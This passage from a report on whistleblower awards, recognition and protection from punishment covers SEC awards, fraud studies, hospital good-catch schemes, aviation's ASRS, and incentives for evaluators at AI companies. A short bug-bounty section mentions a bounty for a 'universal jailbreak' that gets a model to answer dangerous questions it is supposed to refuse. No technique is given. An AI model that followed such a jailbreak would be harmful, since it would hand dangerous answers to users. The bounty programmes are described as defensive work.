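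Equity doesn't always encourage silence, because a shareholder who expects to hold on for ten years wants to hear about anything that could destroy the company in that time. The conflict of interest is worst when the harm would fall mainly on outsiders, or when the employee expects to sell before it arrives. Companies can also use equity as a direct threat, as OpenAI did in its exit agreements until 2024. Paying evaluators in cash wouldn't remove every conflict, since they would still depend on the company for a job and may own shares from an earlier role. Cash pay may also change little if the executives who receive the warnings hold equity themselves. Nobody seems to have trialled cash pay for evaluators, so the argument for it rests on theory and on studies of other industries.

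### Executive pay and AI

Few companies tie executive pay to AI. The pay consultancy Pearl Meyer reviewed the 2026 proxy statements (annual filings that explain executive pay) of about 2,500 listed US companies. An early count in Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* found 58 companies (2%) that included AI in executive incentives. Pearl Meyer's *What AI Incentives Reveal About a Company's Strategy* (2026) reported 65 (2.6%) by August. Only about nine of the 65 (14%) used an explicit AI measure. Most of the others included AI in a broader goal or considered it when judging an individual executive.

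Most of these measures reward companies for using AI. One industrial company replaced an environmental, social and governance component of its annual bonus plan with an AI adoption measure worth roughly 5%. Haggerty warns that a measure of deployment may reward the rollout of tools that nobody meaningfully uses. Such a measure could also affect candour, because an executive paid for adoption loses money when an employee's report delays a rollout. However, Haggerty describes one organisation where an executive's personal goals include setting guidelines for AI use and managing the associated risks.

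Neither count identifies a frontier AI developer that ties pay to the safety of its models. Pearl Meyer suggests that companies building such models might give more weight to technical progress, platform performance or outcomes for critical staff, but does not mention safety. The nearest precedent at a large AI company is probably Microsoft's 2024 decision to tie part of its senior leaders' pay to cybersecurity.

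## Does paying people to report problems bring out more and better reports?

An organisation can pay for reports of problems instead of paying for a clean record. Governments pay people who report lawbreaking, usually after a successful case. Employers pay staff for internal reports or set a quota for them. Companies pay bounties to outsiders who find flaws in their products. A government award can exceed a lifetime's salary, while an employer's reward may be a gift card, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. Most of the good evidence concerns government awards for exposing fraud.

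### How the SEC's awards work

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, has run the best-known award programme since 2011. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act, a response to the 2008 financial crisis. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a person qualifies for an award by voluntarily providing original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The award is 10% to 30% of the money collected, so a tip that brings in $10 million earns $1 million to $3 million. If the SEC expects the maximum award to be $5 million or less, it normally pays the full 30%, unless the whistleblower took part in the wrongdoing, delayed unreasonably or interfered with the company's own reporting system.

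The SEC pays whistleblowers a share of the money it collects, so someone who provides good information can still receive nothing. In September 2025 the SEC recognised a whistleblower who had identified key witnesses and saved its staff a lot of time, but it paid no award because it had collected no money.

Whistleblowers can send tips anonymously through a lawyer and still qualify for an award, according to the National Law Review. In the model of the reporter's choice, the award raises R, the reward for reporting, and anonymity lowers q, the chance of retaliation.

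*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the latest annual figures, for the year to 30 September 2026. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the figures for earlier years.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Awards to individuals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
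| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Wang's headline was premature. It appeared in August 2026, when the total stood at $88 million, and the SEC awarded another $70 million in the remaining weeks. But Wang also found that three people had received nearly 90% of the $88 million, and that the median award was below $500,000. For an employee deciding whether to risk a career, the median is probably a better guide than the average.

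### Who exposes fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They began with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find whose actions first led to the fraud's exposure. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's own directors and managers. Employees exposed 17% of these 152 frauds, more than any other group. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

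Some of these employees could expect a reward. The False Claims Act lets people who expose fraud against the US government sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees have this option much more often than other employees do. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries.

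These percentages imply about nine frauds out of 22 in healthcare and 18 out of 130 elsewhere, so the finding rests on a small number of people. Dyck and colleagues tested whether the difference arose because employees in regulated industries are more sensitive to wrongdoing, or because healthcare companies have fewer layers of management, which would let more people see what executives are doing. Neither explanation accounted for it. The study includes only frauds that came out, so it can't show how many stayed hidden.

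Among employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Three whistleblowers who had settled False Claims Act cases received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, but such cases could take five to ten years.

If q in the model is 0.82 instead of 0.02 and the other invented values stay the same, the expected cost of retaliation rises to $410,000. The expected award then has to exceed $408,200 to make reporting worthwhile. At the SEC's 2026 average of $2.4 million, the employee would need about a 17% chance of winning an award. At $500,000, the employee would need an 82% chance. This calculation overstates the danger, since a change of duties costs much less than a lost career and an anonymous tipster is harder to punish. But it suggests that anonymity may matter as much as money.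 Cutting q from 0.82 to 0.10 is worth $360,000 to this employee, with certainty and without a five-year wait.

### Do awards prevent fraud?

Awards might also deter managers from committing fraud. This is hard to test because the Dodd-Frank programme applied to every listed US company at almost the same time. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used state laws to identify a comparison group. By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had false claims laws broad enough to cover financial fraud. If one of those states' pension funds held shares in a company, an employee who exposed accounting fraud there could already earn a reward. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for these companies than for others. The likelihood of fraud at the other companies fell by 12% to 22% relative to this group.

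Berger and Lee estimated that likelihood using a score calculated from financial statements, which reflects factors such as business performance and outside financing, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* A lower score could mean less fraud, or it could mean that managers had found less conspicuous ways to commit it. In a summary of their study, Berger and Lee combine the midpoint of their range, 17%, with an outside estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are engaged in fraud. This implies about two fewer fraudulent companies in every hundred. They also found that the state laws had reduced the likelihood of fraud by 11.5%, and by more where whistleblowers stood to earn more, which is good evidence that the money itself matters.

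Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu reached a similar conclusion by studying abnormal accruals, which are income and expenses that a company books before cash changes hands, in amounts that its business doesn't seem to explain. In an early version of their study, which they describe in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (2018), these accruals fell by about 11% after the programme began. The fall was larger among US companies than Canadian ones, and healthcare companies, whose employees could already earn awards under the False Claims Act, showed no significant fall.

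In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis estimates that whistleblower settlements worth $1.9 billion deterred further fraud, saving nearly $19 billion for Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for older people. The estimate comes from case studies of successful lawsuits, so a typical lawsuit probably saves less.

These studies find less fraud, but that does not show that staff became more candid. If managers cheat less because they fear a whistleblower, employees will have less to report.

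### False reports and bypassed managers

Critics worry that large awards attract false accusations. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting shareholder suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and found that such suits made up a smaller share in healthcare than elsewhere. This is only indirect evidence against the worry, because the suits were brought by shareholders rather than staff. People also have little financial reason to invent an accusation when the award depends on a successful case, and under the False Claims Act they must spend time and money bringing a lawsuit.

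Useless tips are a bigger problem. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Sending a tip takes very little effort, so even a tiny chance of an award can make it seem worthwhile. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year, but its staff still have to deal with the tips.

A more serious objection is that employees will go straight to the government and leave the company no chance to fix the problem. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap the award at 10% of the recovery for anyone who sues without first using the employer's reporting system. The institute belongs to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. On a $10 million recovery, the cap would cut the largest possible award from $3 million to $1 million.

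The SEC's rules already give employees some reason to report internally. Doing so can increase the award, and an employee who then goes to the SEC within 120 days is treated as having reported to it on the date of the internal report. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* describes interviews with 22 company insiders who had helped to bring major cases, 18 of whom had first tried to get the problem fixed internally. People whose companies fixed the problem would not have been in that sample, so it is weak evidence of how often internal reports succeed.

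SEC awards may even improve internal reporting, because a company that wants to hear about problems first has to give its staff a reason to report them internally. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, attribute the fall in likely fraud to better internal whistleblower programmes and more capable audit committee members. Companies with weaker internal systems changed the most. Baloria, Marquardt and Wiedman (2015), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Whistleblower Provisions*, found that companies that had lobbied against the awards, warning that the programme would undermine their internal systems, had significantly weaker systems than other companies. Perhaps they had the most to fear from employees who reported problems outside the company.

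### Waiting for the harm to grow

An award that grows with the fine gives an employee a reason to wait. Suppose a fraud would lead to a $5 million fine if reported today and a $20 million fine if reported in two years. An award of 20% would be $1 million now or $4 million later. An employee who cares only about money would expect to gain more by waiting if there is more than a 25% chance that nobody else will report the fraud in the meantime.

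The SEC tries to prevent this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, which it did eight times in fiscal 2025. Those reductions show that some people report late, although they may do so out of fear or doubt as well as greed. In the example, halving the award after two years would raise the break-even chance from 25% to 50%. A cap on awards would also help, because people gain nothing by waiting once the award has reached its maximum.

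Neither remedy helps below the $1 million threshold. Someone who notices a $300,000 fraud in its first month gets no award for reporting it, but may get one if the fraud grows. Near misses never qualify, so the programme doesn't pay for the warnings safety managers most want, those given before anyone suffers a loss.

### When money weakens the motive

The model of the reporter's choice left out duty. Let D be what doing the right thing is worth to an employee, and suppose that a payment leaves only a fraction c of it. Offering a reward R then encourages reporting only if

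R > (1 − c)D

Suppose an employee's intrinsic motivation to report a problem is worth $3,000 to them, and being paid halves it. A $1,000 reward would make them less likely to report, because it is smaller than the $1,500 of motivation they lose, while a $1 million reward would easily outweigh that loss. Crowding out should therefore be a bigger problem for an employer's gift cards than for the SEC's awards.

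In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) tested in the laboratory whether payment crowds out other motives for reporting. Participants playing employees could report a manager whose lawbreaking helped the firm but harmed society. The experiment varied whether participants were paid for reporting, whether others would judge their decision, and whether the public knew about the harm. Payment made people substantially more likely to report, and it did not substantially weaken the motives that came from expecting to be judged. Social judgement encouraged reporting when the public was aware of the harm and discouraged it when the public was less aware. This is worrying for risks that only specialists understand, since an employee who reports one may look disloyal to everyone else.

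Other experiments found that money can backfire. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* reports one in which a reward scheme discouraged whistleblowing in certain contexts. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel's *The Incentives Matrix* (2010) asked American employees how they would respond to illegal conduct at work under laws that offered a reward, imposed a duty to report or protected them from retaliation. When people found the conduct morally offensive, a reward added little, and a small one could be less effective than a duty to report alone. Money mattered more when the conduct didn't bother them much. The situation was imagined, though, and people may not like to admit that they would report for the money.

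The same effect can occur in real decisions. Education ministry employees in Afghanistan could report colleagues' absences in confidence, and some were offered payment for doing so. Among those told what penalties absentees might face, 15% reported somebody when no payment was offered, but only 10% did when it was. Among those guaranteed that their reports would not reach the government, the offer of payment raised the share from 6% to 12%. The employees seem to have wanted less absence but disliked taking money for harming a colleague. Many safety reports also get a colleague into trouble, so this case probably resembles an ordinary workplace more than a $35 million fraud settlement does.

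An employer could avoid the problem by giving the money to someone other than the whistleblower. Kelly, Lennard and Tian studied employers' internal programmes and compared cash with "prosocial" rewards, which benefit others. The prosocial rewards made people more likely to report than no reward did, and motivated them no less than cash. Weak evidence suggested that they worked by making whistleblowing seem more moral.

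### Paying for near misses

A court or regulator decides whether a fraud report was right before anyone collects an award. Employers who pay for near-miss reports usually have no such test, so they tend to pay for each report or require a certain number.

Trainee doctors file few incident reports, so some American teaching hospitals have offered them bonuses if enough of them report. Reports generally rose, but the hospitals often introduced training and reminders at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the rise the bonuses caused. A higher count also does not show that the extra reports were useful. Carl Macrae's *The Problem with Incident Reporting* (2016) argues that healthcare borrowed the idea of collecting reports from aviation but put too little effort into investigating them.

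Transocean had its crews on the *Deepwater Horizon* fill in cards about the safe and unsafe behaviour they saw. Lloyd's Register, a safety consultancy, surveyed the rig's crew in March 2010, the month before the explosion. Nearly everyone it interviewed thought the card system was counterproductive, and workers had entered fake data to get around it. This distorted the picture of safety on the rig. The problem was the demand for cards more than any payment for them, but paying per card would give workers another reason to invent entries.

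Suppose a factory receives 200 near-miss reports a year, of which 40%, or 80, are useful. It then offers $50 per report. Reports triple to 600, but only 15%, or 90, are useful. The factory has paid $30,000 for ten more useful reports, or $3,000 each. If each report takes half an hour to read, the factory also needs 200 more hours of reading, or 20 hours for each extra useful report.

The scheme may still be worth the money if one of the ten extra useful reports prevents an explosion. But this gain depends on somebody reading all 600 reports. If the safety team has time for only 300, chosen at random, it will find about 45 useful ones, down from 80 before the scheme began. Employees whose reports go unread will also learn that reporting is futile, which lowers p, the chance that a report changes something.

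Paying only for useful reports discourages filler but can also discourage ambiguous early warnings. The model's employee who thought there was a 50% chance of being mistaken, and faced little danger of retaliation, needed another $200 to make reporting worthwhile. A $300 payment for any honest report would be enough. If the employer paid the $300 only when the problem proved real, the payment would be worth $150 on average, and the employee would stay quiet. An employer therefore has to choose between reading more bad reports and missing some good ones. Good field evidence on how to balance the two seems to be lacking.

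### Bug bounties at AI companies

Software companies have an easier task, because they can check most reported flaws by reproducing them. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how OpenAI greatly increased its payments for reports of security flaws in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can earn a base payment of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI multiplies the base payment for high-quality reports, since a reliable demonstration of the flaw helps engineers fix it. It also pays larger bonuses to researchers who move up a five-tier loyalty scheme.

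Some bounties cover how an AI model behaves as well as the security of the software. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that reliably gets a model to answer dangerous questions it is supposed to refuse.

These bounty schemes pay for the quality of reports rather than the number, and they may well make products safer. But they provide little evidence about whether a company's own staff speak up. An independent researcher who finds a flaw can easily demonstrate it, and has no manager to embarrass, no promotion to lose and usually no shares in the company. Bounties don't cover other problems an employee may want to report, such as a team rushing its safety tests or an executive ignoring a warning.

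OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) responds to a question about whether the company has incentive programmes for the responsible disclosure of risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The answer covers reports from third parties, a public feedback form, the company's bug bounty and grants for cybersecurity research, but does not mention rewards for employees. A company could have an excellent bounty programme while its employees are afraid to report problems, so bounty payments are not evidence of candour inside the company.

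### Awards for reporting legal conduct

Governments could offer AI employees awards like the SEC's, which pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the fine. But these awards would pay nothing if the company had broken no law, and many of the things people fear from AI companies may be legal, such as releasing a model whose dangers nobody understands well or dropping a safety test that no law requires.

Securities law could cover part of this gap. A company that lied to investors about its safety tests might face a large penalty, and an employee who exposed the lie might earn an award. But both depend on the lie, so an equally reckless company that had said nothing about its tests might face no penalty. The money available also depends on how actively the regulator pursues cases. The SEC (2026) reported orders for $1.095 billion in its latest fiscal year, across all kinds of securities violations.

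Even where an AI law applies, the fine may be small compared with what employees have at stake. California's 2025 law on frontier AI developers caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It pays no awards, but if it paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalty, they would get at most $300,000 per violation. At 10%, the award would be at most $100,000, less than the $150,000 that the evaluator in the earlier example would lose if the company's share price fell by 5%.

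A government could instead pay a fixed amount for any report that an expert panel judged important, whether or not the company had broken the law. This would cover near misses, and people would no longer have a reason to delay reporting in the hope of a larger fine. The panel would have to decide which warnings about legal conduct to pay for, often without knowing whether the feared harm would ever happen. It would also need confidential information about the models, which companies would have strong reasons to withhold.

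## Do praise and awards change what employees do?

Thanking people costs much less than paying them, and a manager can do it without waiting for a court or panel to decide whether a report was right. Economists have run several good field experiments on recognition, but nearly all of these measured effort or attendance, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether recognition affects risk reporting.

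An award can motivate employees by raising their standing among colleagues, or by making them feel grateful and want to give something back. Employees also learn from it what their employer values. When a boss thanks an engineer for reporting a loose cable, the engineer learns that somebody read the report. Knowing this may encourage the engineer to report again more than the pleasure of being thanked does.

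When an employee is praised, colleagues who did the same thing last year without thanks may feel cheated. People may aim for whatever wins the award rather than the conduct it is meant to encourage. A prize for doing something can also suggest that most people don't do it.

### Experiments where recognition worked

In Kosfeld and Neckermann's *Getting More Work for Nothing?* (2011), students worked on a database project for an international charity. Some learned at the start that the best performer would receive a congratulatory card with no cash value. This offer raised performance by about 12% on average.

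In *Employee Recognition and Performance*, Bradler, Dur and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of unexpected thank-you cards. They hired 363 people, mostly students, for a three-hour data-entry job in Germany, paid each a flat €25 in advance and put them in rooms of about eight. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. After two hours, a research assistant interrupted work in every room and, in some rooms, handed out cards signed by the head of the institute. When only some workers got a card, the assistant said that these were the best performers so far and that the head hadn't managed to sign enough cards for everyone.

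The Innovation Growth Lab, which catalogues trials of this kind, gives the effects on work after the interruption, compared with rooms that received no cards:

| Who got a card | Whole room | Recipients | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | +5.2% | +5.2% | – |
| The best three | +7.3% | +3.3% | more than +10% |
| The best one | +5.6% | close to zero | +6.6% |

The differences between the three whole-room figures are small enough to be due to chance. Surprisingly, the last two columns show that the people who received no recognition improved most.

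Bradler and colleagues explain this with a model in which people want to work about as hard as everyone else but don't know how hard that is. The normal level of effort, y, could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each worker starts with a private hint that is "high" with probability y. A worker with a high hint expects y to be about 0.67 and works at that level. If three other people then receive cards, this worker learns that at least three colleagues were also working hard, and raises the estimate to about 0.77. If the worker receives a card instead, they learn that others were probably doing less, and lower the estimate to about 0.60.

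The card therefore gives recipients a reason to slow down. They did not clearly do so in the experiment, perhaps because gratitude offset the effect. Accuracy hardly changed either, but workers were already getting only 1.5% of entries wrong, so there was little to improve. The experiment also covers only the hour after a single card. In a study of call-centre awards, Neckermann, Cueni and Frey (2012) found that an employee's first award had a substantially larger effect than later ones.

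Awards can also have longer-lasting effects. For *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) worked with experienced editors of the German-language Wikipedia to create the Edelweiss with Star, an award for newcomers. Every month for 11 months, Gallus screened out vandals and advertisers and then picked 150 of the remaining new editors at random. Each received a picture of the award on their discussion page and had their pseudonym added to an official list. The following month, 42% of the 1,617 recipients were active, compared with 35% of the 2,390 editors who had passed the same screening but did not receive the award. The gap was smaller in the fourth quarter, at 26% against 23%, but remained statistically significant until the fifth. Some recipients won higher awards in the first two quarters, so the first award may not explain the whole effect.

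Gallus also cautions against relying too heavily on one surprising result. If one in ten ideas like this is true, a statistically significant finding from an experiment of this size has about a 69% chance of being right. If only one in a hundred is true, the chance falls to 17%. A few successful repetitions would raise that chance a great deal.

These experiments mix thanks with information about who did best. *Awards unbundled* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014) describes an experiment that separated the two by varying the awards in a year-long training programme for health workers in Zambia. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, the experiment covered 314 trainees from 162 rural communities. Recognition from the employer and making achievement visible to others both raised performance. Letting trainees compare themselves with one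 another lowered it, especially among the weaker ones. The effects began when the researchers announced the schemes, before anyone had won an award.

Ashraf and colleagues suggest that weak trainees put in less effort to avoid finding out how able they were, since a low rank hurts less if you barely tried. This is compatible with the German result, where learning that others had done better made people work harder. The German workers had no warning that anyone would rank them and no reason to expect it to happen again, so they couldn't protect themselves by trying less beforehand.

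Recognition may also do less for people who already think their work matters. Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) varied how meaningful a job seemed and what workers received for it. Money raised effort whether or not the work seemed meaningful, but recognition raised it less when the work seemed meaningful. This is a reason to expect only modest effects from recognition in hospitals, and perhaps in AI companies, where many safety staff presumably took the job because they think the work is important. The point about AI companies is a guess, because no published study seems to have tested staff recognition inside one.

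### Experiments where it backfired

Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational spillovers from awards*, studied an attendance award at one of five industrial laundry plants. Workers who had often been late, presumably the people the award was aimed at, became more punctual. But workers also gamed the eligibility rules, and the improvement did not become a habit.

The award did more harm among the plant's most reliable employees. Those with excellent attendance records became less punctual in periods when they couldn't win. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The dirty laundry of employee award programs*, workers with above-average attendance before the scheme also became 8% less efficient at daily laundry tasks, which the award didn't cover. Gubler and colleagues think these workers found it unfair that the company was recognising people who had only just started turning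 up on time, when they themselves had done so for years without thanks.

This resembles the multitask problem, except that the neglected tasks suffered because of resentment as well as competition for effort. One plant is a small sample, and something else may have changed there around the same time. Awards can also improve work they don't reward. *Awards at work* (Neckermann, Cueni and Frey, 2014) found that call-centre employees who won an award for voluntary activities did better at their main job afterwards, mostly in ways hard for a manager to observe. The effect was short-lived and came mainly from weaker performers.

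The largest of these experiments had the most discouraging result. *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards* (Robinson, Gallus and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial with 15,329 pupils in American schools. Some pupils were told in advance that they could earn an award for perfect attendance, others received a surprise award for perfect attendance in a previous month, and a control group got neither. AERA's *Study Snapshot* (2019) reports that the vast majority of teachers and administrators surveyed said their schools used such awards.

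The promised awards had no effect on average while they were on offer, and attendance fell once they were withdrawn. The certificates given as surprise awards were meant to reduce absences but increased them by 8% in the following month, according to Edutopia. That is not a large change, since a pupil who would have missed one day a month would now miss 1.08.

Follow-up surveys suggested that pupils took the award to mean they had attended more than their classmates and more than the school expected, and so felt entitled to a day off. The conformity model predicts this response from people who receive a card. In the German experiment, people who received no card made up for this by working harder, because they had watched the assistant hand cards to the others. There is much less reason to expect that when the award is a letter sent to another pupil's home.

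Reporting risks is often part of the job too, so an award for it may suggest that management considers it optional. Robinson told Quartz that there may be "something negative about giving an award for something that is expected of you", but was hesitant to generalise. However, the German cards rewarded ordinary paid work and did no harm. Caution is probably most justified where most people already report, because staff on a ward where hardly anyone does already know that reporting is rare and would not learn it from an award.

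### Good-catch awards in hospitals

There is little research on recognition for reporting. The main exception is research on near misses, because many hospitals give "good catch" awards to staff who report them. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, supports the practice. *Good Catch Award*, from Thunder Bay Regional Health Sciences Centre in Canada, publicly names and praises two staff members who were confirming a surgical patient's details when one noticed that the date of birth on the patient's wristband was wrong.

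Employees could report more near misses than they do. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. In the previous year, 1,551 of them had seen at least one near miss, most often a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 478 of those nurses (30.8%) had formally reported one.

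The share of near misses reported was probably lower still, because a nurse who saw five and reported one counts as having reported. The survey gives numbers in bands, such as two to five events. If we use the middle of each band, and 11 for "more than 10", the nurses saw about 6,500 near misses and reported about 1,260, or 19%. This figure is rough because several nurses may have seen the same event, and one report would then have been enough.

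The best-known good-catch scheme began in 2008 at a cancer centre with 16 operating rooms in Johns Hopkins Hospital, Baltimore. *Patient safety reporting systems* (Herzer, Mirrer and colleagues, 2012) describes how a team from several professions reviewed the reports, tried to remove each hazard, gave an award to the people who had found it, and later checked whether the improvement had lasted. The centre gave awards for 29 hazards, and 25 of the improvements (86%) lasted. One award was for reporting unusually concentrated vials of heparin, a blood thinner, that could have caused an overdose. Another was for reporting a rapid-infusion device that staff found hard to control.

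These fixes probably made patients safer, but they are weak evidence that the awards changed what employees did. The main results are counts of hazards and lasting improvements, not of reports before and after the awards, and there is no comparison with a similar unit that gave no awards. The 86% also applies to award-winning reports, which the team presumably took most seriously.

The award was only one of six steps, and the others may matter more. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's note on the study says that many hospitals don't reliably tell staff what came of the errors they reported. A Johns Hopkins nurse who saw the heparin vials removed had good reason to report the next hazard, even without a certificate. When reports rise after a hospital introduces awards, the awards may not be the cause, because the hospital often changes its reporting system too. *Voluntary Medical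 Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, which describes a project in an emergency department, attributes a dramatic increase in doctors' reports to an easy-to-use online form and a promise not to punish.

Awards also don't reduce the paperwork involved in reporting. For *Fix and forget or fix and report*, researchers interviewed hospital staff about incidents they had dealt with but not reported. One nurse described a colleague on a hectic shift who picked up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, noticed the mistake and put the bag back. Staff were supposed to report this as a near miss, but the nurse said "we would drown in paperwork if we did that". A monthly prize for one of these reports would hardly make up for the work of writing them all.

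One American hospital found that staff often nominated colleagues for things that were already part of their jobs. Its leaders wanted to hear about these cases without making the award less meaningful, so they added two more levels of award, including one for people who stop work because of a safety concern. This is a sensible answer to the problem Robinson raises, but it also means that people can dispute three sets of criteria instead of one.

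### Praise for admitting a mistake

In the Thunder Bay case, the praise went to the people who noticed the error rather than to whoever had put the wrong date on the wristband. The Johns Hopkins examples concern a drug's packaging and a badly designed device, neither of which was the fault of anyone on the ward. These reports are among the easiest to make. Reporting is much harder for a nurse who has given a patient the wrong dose, and none of these experiments tested whether praise makes such a report more likely.

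Praise may not be enough to make frightened employees report incidents. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* reviews research on incident reporting and finds that fear dominates, including fear for one's reputation, finances and legal position. In the model of the reporter's choice, the frightened employee would need a further benefit worth $8,200 to find reporting worthwhile, and a thank-you card is worth less than that to most people.

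Praise is more likely to sway the worker who kept quiet because reporting seemed futile. To that worker, the report was worth $100 but took $200 of effort, so thanks worth slightly more than $100 would be enough. Thanks would also be enough if it persuaded the worker that the chance of change was 3% instead of 1%, because the report would then be worth $300. Praise should therefore do most to encourage reports of small hazards in places where people are not afraid, and least to encourage the admissions that managers most need to hear.

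Public praise could even make some admissions harder. Naming an employee for reporting their own mistake tells everyone who made it. If this raises the chance of retaliation by one percentage point, the employee in the model loses $5,000 on average, so the award would have to be worth more than that to leave them better off. When an employee is named for catching a colleague's mistake, the colleague may feel humiliated and resent the winner.

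### Designing an award

Whether to announce an award in advance depends on its purpose. Surprise thanks can't prompt an employee's first report, because they come after it. They may encourage a second one, and perhaps a first one from a colleague who hears about them. An announced award can encourage people who have never reported, but it also gives them criteria to game. If the prize goes to whoever files the most reports, an employee may file four about one faulty valve. A manager could instead tell everyone that useful reports will get a reply and thanks, without saying what wins a prize. No experiment has tested this for risk reporting.

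The Zambian results suggest leaving out rankings. Ranking people by how many reports they make would be a particularly bad idea, because that number depends on how many hazards they happen to see. It could also embarrass those who report least, who may have the most to fear.

There is less evidence on team awards. Thanking all eight workers in the German experiment did about as well as thanking only the best one, so a manager need not single people out. But those workers did separate tasks and each received a card, which isn't the same as one award for a team. If one nurse reports a hazard over the objections of five colleagues, an award to all six may annoy the nurse, who was the only one who deserved it. A team award would be easier to justify when several people helped to find or fix the problem.

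Resentment like that at the laundry is harder to avoid. An organisation starting an award scheme could begin by using its old records to find and thank the people who were already reporting. This costs almost nothing and might also show newer staff that reporting is normal there. It would not work where the old reports were confidential.

### Thanking someone whose name must stay secret

Suppose an engineer reports, in confidence, that a team has been skipping safety tests, and the report leads to a fix. If the company named the engineer at a staff meeting to show that it welcomes such reports, it would expose the engineer to the team's anger and warn other employees that it might name them too if it liked their reports.

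Gallus's experiment gives some hope that praise can work without revealing who the recipient is. The Wikipedia award went to editors using pseudonyms, and only the recipients knew who was behind the pseudonyms. Few seemed interested in showing it off, as only 94 of the 1,617 (5.8%) had displayed it on their personal page by May 2015. A company could send private thanks through the confidential channel and explain what the employee's report fixed. The employee would still get most of the information that praise conveys and would miss only the status.

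A public announcement can reveal who made a report even if it doesn't name them. If a newsletter thanks "a colleague who raised concerns about last month's tests" and only five people knew about those tests, the team can narrow the source to those five. The company could wait and then describe several fixes together, without saying which began with a confidential report. It could also ask the engineer, who knows better than head office what the team could guess.

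People who need confidentiality can never win an award that requires a public ceremony, so staff would see the company praising only reports that were safe to make openly. The company would avoid this by letting every winner choose to receive the award privately, provided that it doesn't publish how many choose this. In a small department, announcing five awards but naming only four winners could be enough to start people guessing who the fifth is.

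## Does protection from punishment bring out more reports?

People who report their own mistakes give their employer or regulator evidence it could use against them. Thanking them does little to reduce that risk, but a promise not to punish them might. Aviation regulators have made such promises since the late 1960s, and much of the evidence on whether they work comes from aviation.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

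On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They told United, which warned its own pilots. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the reporting system that followed, says United had no means of sharing the warning with other airlines.

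The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, set up a reporting programme in April 1975 and ran it itself. According to General Aviation News (2012), nobody submitted a report. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that pilots and controllers distrusted the FAA because it could punish them and because they believed it had manipulated or left out data they had given it for an earlier study of near collisions.

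The FAA then asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA wanted to study human error and had no power to discipline anyone. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 and, as Billings recorded, received 1,464 reports in its first quarter.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the system works today:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes an event on a form, which has a strip for their name and contact details.
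2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. For any other report, NASA can contact the reporter with questions. It stamps the strip with the time, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved. It sends urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act on them.
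5. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it. But it imposes no fine or suspension on a person who can prove that they filed a report and who meets the other conditions.

The person must have sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

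### What the waiver is worth

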